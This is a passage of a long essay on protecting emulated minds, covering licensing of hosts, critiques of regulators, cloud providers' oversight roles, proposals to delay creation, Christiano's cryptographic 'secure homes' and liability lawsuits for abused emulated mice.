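A valid proof also covers only the run it describes. A host could supply a proof for every declared mouse and still run 50 undeclared ones within the meter's margin of error.

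## Should running emulated minds require a licence?

An inspectorate can meter a host's machines only if it knows the host exists. Animal law deals with this by requiring permission in advance. In the European Union, nobody may start an animal experiment until the national authority has weighed the likely harm to the animals against the likely benefits and approved the project. Approval lasts at most five years. British law requires three licences: one for the establishment, one for the project and one for each person who carries out the procedures.

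Without seeing an animal, officials can read a licence application, know whom to hold responsible if something goes wrong, and withdraw the licence. This part of the law would carry over to emulated minds almost unchanged, because the director named on the licence is still one person, who lives at ordinary speed and remembers what happened, even if the host copies an emulated mouse a thousand times.

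Withdrawing a licence needs more care, because a host could comply by deleting the emulated minds. European law requires that animals don't suffer when an establishment loses its authorisation, which in practice means that someone has to go on feeding them. For emulated minds, the withdrawal order should require the host to pause them, save their states and hand them over. If custodians hold the keys to the saved states, as attested hardware would allow, they can also refuse to release the keys to a host that has lost its licence.

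### What a licence could ask for

Birch (2024), a philosopher who works on animal sentience, proposes in *The Edge of Sentience* that any company should need a licence if it tries to create an artificial "sentience candidate", or if its work carries even a small risk of creating one. A system is a sentience candidate if the evidence makes it irresponsible to ignore the possibility that it can feel pleasure or pain. The evidence must also be good enough to show what might harm the system and what precautions would help. A faithful emulation of a mouse would almost certainly qualify. Birch mentions emulated animal brains as systems that might feel without being especially intelligent.

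To get the licence, a company would have to sign up to a code of good practice, and help pay for writing one if none existed. Under the code Birch tentatively suggests, the company would have to explain how the benefits of its work could balance the risks, and an independent panel would assess the explanation. The company would also have to disclose what work it was doing and how many sentience candidates of each type it was producing. If a system behaved in a way that scientists treat as a sign of sentience in animals, the company would have to publish the observation immediately.

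Technology companies tend to resist this much openness. Birch points to British animal research, where nobody may work on sentient animals entirely in secret, but the panel members who read the applications must keep what they learn confidential.

A licence for emulated minds could also require the measures described in earlier sections, such as registered saved states, an approved welfare monitor and a log that inspectors can sample. The host should probably pay a deposit as well, because if it went bankrupt, somebody would have to store its minds or keep them running. European governments already make landfill operators set money aside for closing their sites.

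The licence should limit the number of painful trials too, because emulated trials may be so cheap that laboratories run far more of them. Suppose a laboratory replaces n painful trials on living mice with m trials on emulated mice. Let p be the probability that the emulations can feel pain, and assume that the trials hurt them as much as living mice if they can. The expected number of painful trials falls only if

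pm < n

If 1,000 emulated trials replace 100 living ones, the change is an improvement only if the chance that the emulations feel pain is below 10%. If the licence allows no more emulated trials than the living trials they replace, the change is an improvement unless the emulations are certain to feel pain.

The hardest part of Birch's scheme is deciding who needs a licence. A broad rule would cover the whole AI industry, while one limited to research with a clear route to sentience would probably miss the most intelligent systems. The decision is easier for emulations because scanning and rebuilding a brain is always deliberate, so the law could specify which animals' brains require a licence to emulate. Lawmakers would still have to decide how to treat partial models, such as the mouse cortex simulation on Fugaku.

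### Who would regulate the regulators?

Chomanski thinks a licence might help but doubts that the people in charge of licensing would do it well. His argument starts with a thought experiment in which a genie offers to turn a frozen embryo into a child with a good chance of a decent life, but only if the child always carries an implant controlled by a man called Balthasar. Balthasar could press a button to change the child's mood, intelligence or personality, or to kill the child.

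Chomanski thinks it would be acceptable for the genie to make the offer and for Balthasar to accept it if everyone in Balthasar's world always did what justice requires. If everyone were cruel, both would be acting wrongly. In the real world, most people are mainly self-interested, so whether the offer and acceptance are acceptable depends on what would stop Balthasar from abusing his power. Chomanski argues that scientists who create emulated minds are in Balthasar's position.

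He rejects both a ban and a complete absence of rules, so someone has to vet the people who want to create emulated minds, monitor those who get permission, and punish those who abuse it. But the people doing these jobs, like the scientists, may put their own interests first or know too little to help.

To see how such bodies perform, Chomanski looks at four comparable cases:

- **Parental licensing.** Some philosophers have proposed that parents should need a licence. Christopher Freiman objects that politics would often shape the test more than evidence about good parenting. Chomanski expects interest groups to capture licences for emulated minds in the same way, especially if creating them brings money or prestige.
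- **Child protection.** Chomanski cites several studies that found no effect on children's wellbeing from mandatory reporting or from investigations by child protection services. He also mentions anecdotal evidence of officials abusing their positions.
- **Research ethics boards.** One scholar he cites is very critical of their record. Others say that there are no workable criteria for judging how well the boards protect people.
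- **The Animal Welfare Act.** It excludes farm animals and the rats and mice that laboratories use most. Some legal scholars say that the government enforces the rest of the Act too weakly, and one argues that the Act makes animals worse off.

### How strong the evidence is

Parental licensing shows little, because it is only a proposal and Chomanski acknowledges that its results are a matter of speculation.

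The child protection studies are more relevant, but a finding that investigations don't help the children investigated leaves out deterrence, since some parents may behave better because they know someone could report them. Taking children away can also harm them by breaking their bond with their parents. Chomanski observes that emulated minds and their creators would probably lack such a bond, and concludes that less would restrain the creators from abuse. But without that bond, moving a mind to a better host would also usually do it less harm than removal does to a child.

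There are no criteria for judging ethics boards, so it is unclear whether they work. A private body that protected emulated minds would be just as hard to judge.

The Animal Welfare Act is the best evidence for Chomanski's view, and the history of its exclusions strengthens that evidence. In 2000 the Department of Agriculture settled a lawsuit by agreeing to start regulating laboratory rats, mice and birds. Research organisations lobbied against the change, and in 2002 Congress amended the Act to exclude rats, mice and birds bred for research. If emulated mice became profitable, their hosts would probably lobby against regulation too.

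But European law does protect laboratory mice, and European officials are presumably no more virtuous than American ones, so a central regulator can cover the animals that laboratories would most like to leave out. The Envigo case also only partly supports his distrust. The federal government took about ten months to search the site after inspectors first recorded violations, but it did get the dogs out.

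Chomanski prefers private protection agencies that compete for customers, but he cites no data on how well such agencies have protected anyone. This lack of a comparison is the main gap in his evidence. He also thinks the agencies probably wouldn't work for emulated animals, which can't sign contracts. His evidence gives good reasons to watch a licensing authority closely, but it doesn't show that emulated mice would be better off without one.

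Designing the authority differently can address some of his worries. An inspectorate funded by licence fees gains by issuing more licences, so its money should come from elsewhere. A science ministry that wants emulation to succeed shouldn't judge the applications.

Chomanski also considers letting citizens challenge the rules, but doubts that many voters would know or care enough to do so. Birch proposes citizens' panels, whose members would hear evidence and then debate whether a policy is permissible in principle, adequate, reasonably necessary and consistent. This answers part of Chomanski's objection, because a small group can study a question that most voters ignore, but a government could still reject the panel's conclusions.

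### Cloud companies as intermediaries

Many laboratories would rent chips from cloud companies, which could do some of the regulator's work. Heim and colleagues propose that these companies help regulate the most advanced AI, and compare them to banks, which have to identify their customers and help stop illegal payments. The companies would have four roles, which the last column of the table extends to emulated minds.

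| Role | What the company would do | Feasibility in 2024 | Possible use for emulated minds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Securer | Protect the building, machines and network | Probably enough against opportunists, but not against persistent experts | Make saved states harder to steal |
| Record keeper | Keep information about customers and their computing use | High, since companies already collect much of it | Show who rented thirty chips last March |
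| Verifier | Check customers' identities, the type of work and the amount of computing | Likely for identities and very large AI jobs, but not for details hidden in code or data | Compare the computing a host used with the minds it declared |
| Enforcer | Limit or cut off customers who break the rules | High for a whole account, but not for a particular model without seeing the customer's code or data | Stop an unlicensed host |

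Record keeping would be the most useful of these. If a host rewinds an emulated mouse to an earlier state, the cloud company still bills the host for the time the mouse ran and keeps a copy of the bill.

Verification would be harder. Heim and colleagues think that companies could probably recognise the training of a very large AI model from data they already have. But nobody seems to have developed a similar test for emulations. Someone running an emulated mouse on thirty chips would also be a small customer, and Heim and colleagues leave small customers alone, to limit the cost and protect privacy. A European rule they mention makes data centres report their energy use if they have at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment. Fifteen emulated mice, at 33 kilowatts each, would fall below that threshold.

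Enforcement could also hurt the minds it is meant to protect. Heim and colleagues suggest a cloud company could slow a customer's access, switch off a suspicious job or close the account. Slowing the chips could isolate an emulated person. Closing the account could be fatal, because cloud companies usually delete a former customer's files after a while. A licensing law should require the company to pause the mind and keep its saved state until officials decide what to do.

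Heim and colleagues used the example of Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023. Under the order, the Commerce Department was to require American cloud companies to identify their foreign customers and report any that trained a highly capable AI model. Heim and colleagues wanted to extend the record keeping to large domestic customers and add verification and enforcement.

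President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The Commerce Department had proposed a customer-identification rule a year earlier but still hadn't made it final by mid-2025. The proposal was also based on an order that Trump had signed in January 2021 to deal with foreign hackers who rent American servers. He didn't revoke that one, so the department kept a legal basis for requiring identification. An emulated mind might need protection for decades, so Congress should put that protection in a law, which a new president couldn't cancel in a day.

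### Waiting until the minds can be protected

A licensing system assumes that some people should be allowed to run emulated minds. Bradford Saad, who worked with Adam Bradley to develop the monitoring strategy discussed earlier, would rather prevent the creation of digital minds for now. In *Three kinds of digital minds governance*, he distinguishes between preventing their creation, protecting existing ones from mistreatment, and integrating them into society with rights such as owning property or voting.

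Saad thinks we would probably mistreat digital minds if we created them soon, because few people care about them and even those who do know too little about what would be good for them. He also expects preventing their creation to be easier to design than a system to protect them, and to win support from people who worry about AI for other reasons.

Prevention need not last forever. Saad's *Provisionally Preventive Digital Minds Governance* describes four kinds of condition that could end it:

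- a low enough risk of large-scale suffering and other disasters
- technical progress, such as reliable ways to monitor a digital mind's welfare
- better knowledge of which systems are digital minds and what is good for them
- social changes, such as institutions able to protect their basic interests

Saad suggests that a government adopt stricter conditions if its decision would be hard to reverse, though he doesn't say which conditions. This favours strictness with emulations, because once the saved state of a mouse has spread, a government can't recall every copy by banning it later.

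In *Does preventive digital minds governance require a ban*, Saad argues that governments could discourage the creation of digital minds without banning it. Developers would have to test new AI systems for features that suggest moral status. The more of these features a system had, the more tests it would need, the harder it would be to license, and the more its developer would have to record about its treatment. Governments could also tax such systems or make their developers buy insurance against claims of mistreatment. Saad hopes that many companies would avoid these burdens by building equally useful systems without the features.

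This would work less well for emulations. A company may not care whether its AI assistant has the features that suggest moral status, but a laboratory that emulates a mouse usually wants them, because the emulation wouldn't be faithful without them. Extra paperwork might still persuade some researchers to model only the part of the brain they need. Someone studying vision, for example, could leave out the pain pathways. By Saad and Bradley's own reasoning, though, it would then be harder to know what the remaining parts felt, if anything.

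The philosopher Thomas Metzinger has proposed a stronger measure, a moratorium on creating artificial consciousness. Birch considers applying it to all research with a clear route to creating a sentience candidate, including neuron-by-neuron emulation of any animal that is already one. He counts adult insects as sentience candidates, so the moratorium could already stop work on whole-brain fruit fly emulations. He classes nematode worms only as a priority for further investigation, so emulating *C. elegans* would probably still be allowed.

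Birch thinks a moratorium is probably the safest option, but he leans towards licensing because a ban would give up too much. He sees little commercial value in emulating animal nervous systems, but scientists could learn a great deal from emulations and might eventually use them to replace experiments on living animals. A ban meant to protect emulated mice, which may not feel anything, could therefore prolong experiments that hurt living mice.

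A reader of Saad's post argued that waiting could be a moral loss, because we should want to create digital minds if they are more likely to have good experiences than bad ones, and be roughly indifferent if the two are equally likely. This might apply to emulated people with pleasant lives, for those who think it is good to create additional happy people, but it doesn't apply to an emulated mouse that a laboratory runs in order to give it seizures.

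Chomanski also objects that a ban could create a black market run by unscrupulous people. How serious this risk is depends on who the customers would be. Drug companies need results they can show to a regulator, so they would have little use for illegally emulated mice. People who wanted to torment emulated mice for fun would ignore a licensing rule as readily as a ban. The objection is stronger for emulated people, because employers might want cheap workers and families might want to bring back a dead relative. Some of those customers would use a licensed host if they could, and a ban would leave them only illegal ones.

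A government could avoid some of these drawbacks by refusing licences only for the most worrying work. It could allow painless work on emulated animals and postpone painful experiments until scientists had shown that the monitor could recognise pain. It could refuse all licences to run emulated people until the law guaranteed that those people could leave a host.

### When there are too many hosts to license

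Licensing works best when there are few hosts. An inspectorate making 2,000 visits a year could visit each of 600 laboratories more than three times in that year. If two million people ran emulated mice at home, the same inspectorate could visit each of them only once every thousand years on average.

Britain has already had trouble licensing animals in private homes. Dog owners once needed a licence, but by the 1980s only about half of them had one, even though it cost just 37 pence. The government abolished it in Great Britain in 1987. Unlicensed emulated minds would probably be harder to detect than unlicensed dogs, which neighbours could hear barking.

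The price of the hardware will largely decide how many hosts there are. Thirty of the largest AI chips now cost very roughly a million dollars. If the price of that much computing falls tenfold every T years, then after t years it will be

1,000,000 × 10^(−t/T) dollars

If memory prices fell at the rate Sandberg and Bostrom calculated in 2008 (T = 5), an emulated mouse would run on a thousand dollars' worth of equipment after 15 years. Prices have fallen more slowly since then, and with T = 15 it would take 45 years. Better software could make it happen sooner. Once the equipment is that cheap, a government could still use licences to control laboratories and cloud companies, but it couldn't expect to know about every host.

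The first saved state will be much harder to make at home. Schons estimates that mapping a mouse's brain would cost about 100 million dollars. Officials could license the few laboratories able to do this and forbid them to give saved states to unlicensed hosts. But a single leak would defeat this. If 200 hosts have the file and each independently has a 1% chance of leaking it in a given year, the chance of at least one leak that year is about 87%. Fewer hosts, or attested chips that keep the file encrypted, would reduce the risk.

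Some people could run an emulated mind on stolen processing time, without owning or renting a computer. Eckersley and Sandberg (2014), in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, conclude that emulation would be comparatively safe if computer owners can enforce their rights to their machines' processing time. If processing time is easy to steal, they think emulation is more likely to destabilise world politics. They are concerned with human society, but theft would also undermine licensing, because a company could host a tortured emulated mouse without knowing it.

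Criminals already use other people's computers to mine cryptocurrency, but home computers would be poorly suited to emulation because the connections between them are slow. If some signals need to arrive within one millisecond and the internet takes 20, the emulation can run at no more than 5% of real-time speed. A thief would do better with a stolen password to a cloud account, which gives access to fast chips in one building. The account's owner might not notice until the bill arrived. Cloud companies that secure their customers' accounts would therefore also protect emulated minds.

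Eckersley and Sandberg also think it would be safer for emulation to arrive sooner, because slower processors would make its effects more gradual. This is a problem for Saad's proposal to wait. If a mouse emulation arrived soon, it would need a machine room that officials could find and license. After a 30-year moratorium, it might run on a home computer. A delay would give scientists time to develop better welfare monitors, but hobbyists would have no obligation to use them. Governments that choose to wait should track hardware prices and have a licensing system ready before private hosts can afford to run a mouse emulation.

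Eckersley and Sandberg's tentative case for openness is, on welfare grounds, stronger for the emulation software than for the saved states. If researchers publish the software, outsiders can check how it works and help build monitors for it. But if they also publish the saved state of a mouse, anyone with enough chips can run it, with or without a licence.

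## Can emulated minds be protected without relying on an inspector?

An inspectorate can't help a mind on a host it never finds, so some writers have looked for protections that would work anywhere. The most detailed is "secure homes for digital people", a 2021 design by the computer scientist Paul Christiano. He wants an emulated person to control her own surroundings even if a hostile host has a copy of her code. Other proposals would give emulated people money, property or a choice of government to protect themselves with, much as other people do.

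### A home the host can run but not enter

In Christiano's ideal, the person lives in a comfortable virtual home and controls every detail of it. When somebody outside sends her a message, she decides whether to hear it and in what form. She can visit virtual worlds that other people run, limit what they make her feel, and go home whenever she likes. She can also pause herself for as long as she wants.

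To build this, a programmer joins the emulation and the home into one program. Program obfuscation then rewrites the program so that a host can run it without learning how it works inside. Finally, everyone who holds an unprotected copy of the person has to destroy it.

Obfuscation normally applies to a circuit, a fixed calculation that takes an input, gives an output and stops. A person's life doesn't stop after one calculation, so Christiano would obfuscate a "controller" that computes one step at a time. The host stores the person's state as an encrypted file. For each step, it gives the controller that file and any message from outside. The controller has a secret key hidden inside it and does four things:

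1. It checks the signature on the file and refuses to continue if anyone has changed it.
2. It decrypts the file.
3. It runs the person and her home for one step, with the message as input.
4. It encrypts and signs the new state, then returns it to the host with anything she wants to send.

The signature makes the file useless if anyone changes it. This prevents an attack that encryption alone allows, in which a host sets an emulation's pain signals without being able to read them. Christiano adds that the home could use terabytes of memory without adding much to the cost of running a human-like mind, so the emulation could live in some luxury.

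He also lists ways the home could fail. Somebody might break the cryptography. The host could send trillions of malicious messages until one exploited a bug in the home's software, so the software would have to be far more secure than most programs today. The host might also persuade her to hand over her own code.

### Allowing only one history

Persuasion is much easier for a host that can rewind. The host saves the encrypted file, tries one message, and goes back to the saved file if it dislikes her answer. She remembers only the current attempt. Suppose she has a one-in-a-million chance of agreeing to a harmful request on any one attempt. The chance that she agrees at least once is about 63% after a million attempts, and after a billion it is almost certain that she has. Obfuscation can't prevent this, because an ordinary program can run from an old file just as it can from a new one.

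Christiano's remedy is a small piece of trusted hardware with a counter. The chip signs each message together with the current count, then adds one to the count. The controller accepts a message only if the chip has signed it with the count that the person's state requires. Suppose the count is 41 and the host sends the person the message "Your sister is ill." The chip signs it with 41 and moves on to 42. If the host then rewinds her and tries "Your sister is safe," the chip will sign that message only with 42. The rewound state still requires 41, so the controller rejects the message.

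The chip does very little computation. One reader of Christiano's post assumed the chip would sign only a short fingerprint of each message, because sending everything through it would cause so much delay that the person might as well run on the chip. A trusted organisation could keep the count instead, but then every new message would have to make a round trip to that organisation.

If the person wants a second copy of herself, she gives it the public key of another chip, and the copy then accepts only messages that chip has signed. Christiano doesn't discuss rescues, but the same step could help with them if she switched to a chip at her new host when she moved. Her old host would still have her files, but its chip would already have moved past the counts those files accept, so the host couldn't give them any new messages.

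The scheme also limits the damage if the host breaks into the chip. With the attested hardware described earlier, a break-in can expose the unencrypted mind. Under this scheme, it would let the host rewind her but not read her thoughts or edit her state.

Christiano has a second version in case nobody can build a good counter chip. It needs only a device that holds two secrets and reveals whichever one the host asks for, but never both. Before each step, the host gives the controller a message and the serial numbers of 100 new devices for the following step. The controller turns the message and serial numbers into a string of 100 bits. The host must then ask each of its 100 current devices for secret 0 or secret 1, depending on the corresponding bit. A different message would produce a different string, so at least one device would have to reveal its other secret, which it can't do.

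This would use up about three billion devices a year if the person received one message a second. Sending her one bundle of messages a day would reduce the number to 36,500 a year, but she could no longer hold a conversation. A string of 100 bits is also rather short. A host free to prepare messages in advance would find two with the same string after roughly 2⁵⁰ attempts, or a quadrillion, which large computers can manage. Doubling the number of devices would raise that to 2¹⁰⁰ attempts, too many for those computers.

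The third version replaces the trusted device with a quantum computer that nobody has to trust. A quantum computer can hold a superposition, a combination of possible values. Christiano would use mathematical functions for which two different inputs give the same output, and the host's quantum computer would hold a superposition of both inputs. Measuring the superposition collapses it to one input, and finding the other is then too hard. The host can prove that it still has the unmeasured superposition, but it can't make a second one.

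Before each step, the controller would have the quantum computer turn its old secret into a new one and prove that the old one is gone. A host that rewound the person would need a secret that no longer exists. To make an authorised copy, the quantum computer would turn 100 secrets into 400, use 200 to check the work, and give 100 to each copy. Christiano gave this version at least 85% odds of working, but said it needed new ideas and an expert's attention. It would fail if a host had a quantum computer large enough to run the entire home in superposition. It also can't protect a person against copies made before the quantum secret existed. *A quantum algorithm for one-shot signatures* (2026) is about a related tool, a quantum key that can sign only one message.

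None of the three versions stops exact repeats. A host that keeps an old file and all the signed messages that followed can run the same stretch of her life again, and the controller will accept every step. The host can't manipulate her this way, because she does exactly what she did before. But if Duplication is right, a second identical run is a second experience, so a host could make her live through the worst hour of her life many times.

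### What obfuscation costs now

In 2021 Christiano estimated that obfuscation slows computation by a factor of roughly ten billion. An emulation that could otherwise run in real time would then take about 317 years to live through one subjective second. He therefore hoped to obfuscate only a small controller and run the brain by faster methods. One is homomorphic encryption, which he guessed would eventually slow computation by a factor of 100 to 1,000. Another is to have the host do the calculation and prove that it did so correctly, which he could imagine requiring closer to 2 times the computing than 100 times. He wouldn't have been surprised by a total slowdown of a factor of 2, but he also found 10 or 10,000 quite plausible.

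Part of the difficulty is that perfect obfuscation is impossible in general. Perfectly obfuscated code would reveal only what someone could learn by feeding the program inputs and looking at the outputs. *Exact Non-Identity Check and Gate-Teleportation-Based Indistinguishability Obfuscation are NP-hard* (2025) reports that the paper that defined this standard also proved that no method can meet it for every program. Cryptographers now aim for indistinguishability obfuscation. If two programs of the same size always give the same outputs for the same inputs, nobody should be able to tell which of them an obfuscated version came from.

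A simple way to achieve this is to list all the circuits of that size that do the same job, in a fixed order, and always hand out the first. Two equivalent programs then become the same program, so no one can tell them apart. But searching the list takes impossibly long for all but tiny circuits. *A quantum algorithm for one-shot signatures* summarises the search for faster methods. In one early family, the size of the obfuscated program grew as s^10.92, where s is the size of the original, and researchers reduced this to s⁵. For s = 1,000, this cuts the size from about 10³³ to 10¹⁵, before counting large constant factors. With some newer methods, the obfuscated program grows only slightly faster than the original, provided there is a short proof that the programs being compared are equivalent.

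These gains haven't made obfuscation usable. In *Indistinguishability Obfuscation* (2020), Schneier wrote that simple calculations would take several days. In June 2026 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, wrote that with cautious security settings the expected running times exceed the lifetime of the universe, according to Unchained's *Vitalik Buterin calls obfuscation the final boss of cryptography*. He hopes that researchers and AI tools can now reduce the computation required by many orders of magnitude.

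Some of the leading work on obfuscation comes from people connected with Ethereum, who want it for confidential contracts. In *Diamond iO*, Suegami, Bottazzi and Park (2025) replaced one very slow stage with simple matrix multiplication. They estimate that the stage now runs at least 2¹¹⁸ times faster and takes less than 10⁻³¹% of the total running time. The rest of the calculation still takes far too long, and their June 2026 revision describes obfuscation as "far from practical".

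According to PSE's *Machina iO*, a roadmap from an Ethereum Foundation research team, the team had completed 10% of its plan for 2026. The team aimed to obfuscate a program with at least 64 bits of input, which would be the first practical case too large to replace with a table of all the answers. The state of an 8-terabyte mouse emulation has a trillion times as many bits as a 64-bit input.

Christiano's idea of a small controller has fared better than these figures suggest. Suegami and Bottazzi (2025), in *Scalable Private World Computer via Root iO*, propose a single obfuscated circuit that supervises a much larger encrypted calculation and checks proofs that the host did it correctly. They say that if their security assumptions are right, the remaining obstacles are specific engineering problems. Several parties could also prepare the circuit together, and it would stay secure as long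 as at least one of them was honest. An emulated person would then not have to trust a single builder not to keep the key, but she would still have to trust the laboratory that scanned her brain to delete the original file.

Cryptographers are also working on obfuscation for programs that take inputs of any length, which suits an emulated mind that runs for a long time better than a fixed circuit does. *How to use Polynomially-Hard iO* (Dujmovic, Hsieh and colleagues, 2026) shows that one such method can rest on weaker assumptions than before.

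It is less clear whether the security assumptions will hold. Many modern schemes rely on problems about lattices (regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions) because even quantum computers seem unable to solve them. Branco, Jain and Srinivasan (2025) point out that every current lattice-based candidate for obfuscation needs new, non-standard assumptions, and that researchers have already broken many of these.

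On 30 November 2026, the AI company Anthropic published four papers on lattice problems, based on work by its unreleased Claude models. One describes a quantum algorithm that is faster than earlier methods against structured lattices, whose extra regularity makes encryption more efficient. The Block's *A complete nothingburger* (2026) reports that the algorithm is faster only at sizes far beyond those in use, so it doesn't threaten any current system. Anthropic said the result gave it less long-term confidence in structured lattices and more in unstructured ones. CryptoPotato's *Vitalik Buterin Wants New Cryptography After Anthropic's Lattice Papers* explains that the efficient kinds of homomorphic encryption use structured lattices, while a very slow kind does not. If the efficient kinds had to be abandoned, it would be harder to keep the slowdown to the 100 to 1,000 times that Christiano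 hopes for.

The encryption protecting an emulated person would have to last as long as anyone might keep a copy of her file. If the cipher were broken, she could switch to a better one for the system she runs on now, as a bank can, but that would not protect a copy stolen thirty years earlier.

Christiano called the scheme a fun cryptography problem and possible material for science fiction, "not meant to be Serious Business". He expected that some emulated people would eventually be able to afford such protection but most would not, and he hoped the rest would be safe for other reasons. His "plan A" was for people to physically control the computers they ran on.

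### What a hostile host can still do

In the discussion, a reader raised the obvious objection that a host can still delete the person or never run her again. Another reader replied that a host that can't exploit her has little reason to obtain her. For example, someone might offer cheap hosting in order to run thousands of copies as unpaid workers, and secure homes would make that business pointless. This is a good argument about hosts that want something from her, but it doesn't cover a host that is careless, bankrupt, or malicious enough to destroy her with nothing to gain.

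She can refuse every message from such a host, but then she is alone, which the reader compared to solitary confinement. Christiano answered that friends could meet by a call that felt like being in the same room, with each of them safe in a separate home. But the host controls the connection and can cut it. She could invite a friend to run inside her own home, but the friend would have to trust her completely or bring a second secure home to run in. If each home slowed its occupant tenfold, a friend in a home within a home would run a hundred times slower. She would also have to trust the host that the file it supplied was really her friend.

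Backups normally protect people from deletion, but the counter makes them hard to use. A backup made in January has to resume from January's messages, so bringing it up to date requires every signed message the person received after that, in order. A hostile host is unlikely to have kept them. The scheme could let a group of trusted people certify that the main copy was gone and restart the backup without the messages, but the person would lose everything since January, and the group could start a second copy of her by lying.

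Another reader suggested using a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain and that is expensive to forge. The person would refuse to run unless she could read and post to the ledger. She could work out how fast she was running from its dated entries, and regular posts about her state would reveal copies of her that were living different lives. She couldn't count exact copies, because their posts would be identical. Buterin also sees blockchains as the natural complement to obfuscation, which can't prevent copying by itself. A host could still keep her offline, leaving her to choose between running without the ledger and not running at all.

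The reader who worried about deletion also proposed an outside agency to check regularly that everyone was running. It would punish hosts that couldn't show that the people in their care were getting processor time, or that they held an up-to-date copy of each person. The agency would still be an inspector, but with an easier job. It could send each person a random number, and her home could return it with her signature and the number of subjective days she had lived since the last check. The host couldn't forge the reply, and she could add a complaint that only the agency could read. But the agency would need a register of everyone who should answer, and the power to act when someone didn't.

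### Paying for protection and owning the hardware

Chomanski prefers private protection agencies to a single authority. This arrangement depends on emulated people being able to do useful work and earn money. An emulated person who disliked her agency could hire another. If an emulation is the same person as the human whose brain was scanned, that human could sign the contract beforehand. Otherwise, the new person would start life without a contract.

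The plan works best for people who are least at risk of mistreatment. A person with a good income, an open connection and several hosts willing to run her can easily change agencies. Someone whose host takes her earnings and blocks her messages can't hire an agency, and one that finds her anyway may have no way to get paid. The agency also needs some way to make the host obey. If it goes to court, it depends on the public authorities that Chomanski distrusts, and if it uses force, somebody has to restrain the agency.

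He also suggests letting emulated people choose their citizenship. Governments would compete to offer them good conditions in return for their taxes, an arrangement he calls "no protection without taxation". An emulated person could move to a new country in a few days, faster than most human migrants, but her new government would have little power over copies of her left with her old host, unless a counter like Christiano's had made those copies useless. A host that controls her connection can also stop her from leaving.

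Sandberg proposes that emulated people should own the hardware they run on, or have legal protection over it, because it is in a sense their body. He adds that encryption or tamper-resistant chips might help. A hosting company can normally switch off a customer who hasn't paid, but if an emulated person owned the hardware she runs on, switching it off could count as an assault. Ownership would also protect her if the data centre's owner went bankrupt, since creditors couldn't sell her chips.

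Cost would be a serious obstacle at first. If thirty of the largest AI chips cost about a million dollars, the nearly 30,000 chips needed for a detailed human emulation would cost about a billion. Most emulated people would have to rent, so the law would need to give tenants strong rights too. Even owners would rely on others to guard the building and keep the power on.

Chomanski distrusts the people who would write and enforce such laws as much as he distrusts licensing officials. But a judge who gains nothing from mistreating an emulated person is a safer choice to decide the case than that person's host, even if the judge is just as selfish.

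### Could any of this protect a mouse?

Chomanski accepts that an emulated mouse can neither apply for citizenship nor hire a protection agency. Competition between governments gives them a reason to treat emulated people well when those people can choose where to live. But a laboratory chooses where to run its mice, so competition might even make things worse for the mice by giving governments a reason to please the laboratory.

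Owning its hardware would help an emulated mouse only if someone acted as owner on its behalf. American law lets people leave money in trust for a pet, and a similar trust could hold the chips that run the mouse. Someone might set one up for a rescued mouse, but a laboratory has no reason to do so for a mouse it plans to experiment on.

A mouse can't judge messages or decide to pause itself, so a secure home would protect it only if someone else wrote the rules, for instance by building a comfortable virtual cage that accepts no painful input. The counter would work without the mouse understanding it. But the laboratory has the mouse's unprotected file before anybody builds the home, and experiments require giving the mouse new inputs. The law would therefore have to require the laboratory to use a secure home, and an official would have to check that it did.

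Lawsuits remain possible because they ask nothing of the animal. Chomanski suggests allowing other people to sue on behalf of abused emulations and keep part of the damages. If a court would award D, the person suing keeps a share s, the chance of winning is p and the case costs c, it is worth bringing when

psD > c

If damages are $1 million and the person who sues has a 40% chance of winning and would receive 25% of the damages, a lawsuit is worth bringing if it costs less than $100,000. Deterring the host may take much larger damages. If a host gains $50,000 from mistreating its mice and only one instance in a hundred leads to a successful lawsuit, damages have to exceed $5 million. Employees are the most likely to discover abuse, and a share of the damages gives them a reason to come forward.

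Chomanski recognizes that the reward also creates a perverse incentive, because people who make money from abuse cases benefit when abuse happens. This problem could be worse with emulated mice than he describes. If damages rose with the number of victims, someone who found ten tormented mice might wait to sue until the host had made a thousand copies. A technician could torment the mice himself and have a friend sue. Since 1863, American law has paid people to report fraud against the government, and courts can now reduce the reward of anyone who planned the fraud. A law on emulated animals could do the same. It could also make the host pay for every victim but cap the plaintiff's reward and put the rest towards caring for rescued minds.

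Chomanski hopes that liability insurance would limit these temptations. An insurer that had to pay for abuse would want to know how a host treated its mice before selling it a policy, and would probably send a private inspector. That inspector would have as much trouble finding hidden copies as a public one. The insurer would also want to avoid successful claims, and a host can avoid them by hiding abuse as well as by preventing it.

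He also worries that governments might compete for research by narrowing the legal definition of abuse, and says he isn't sure how to solve this. Laboratories could then move to places where nobody could sue them, unless drug regulators refused data from hosts that hadn't accepted outside liability.
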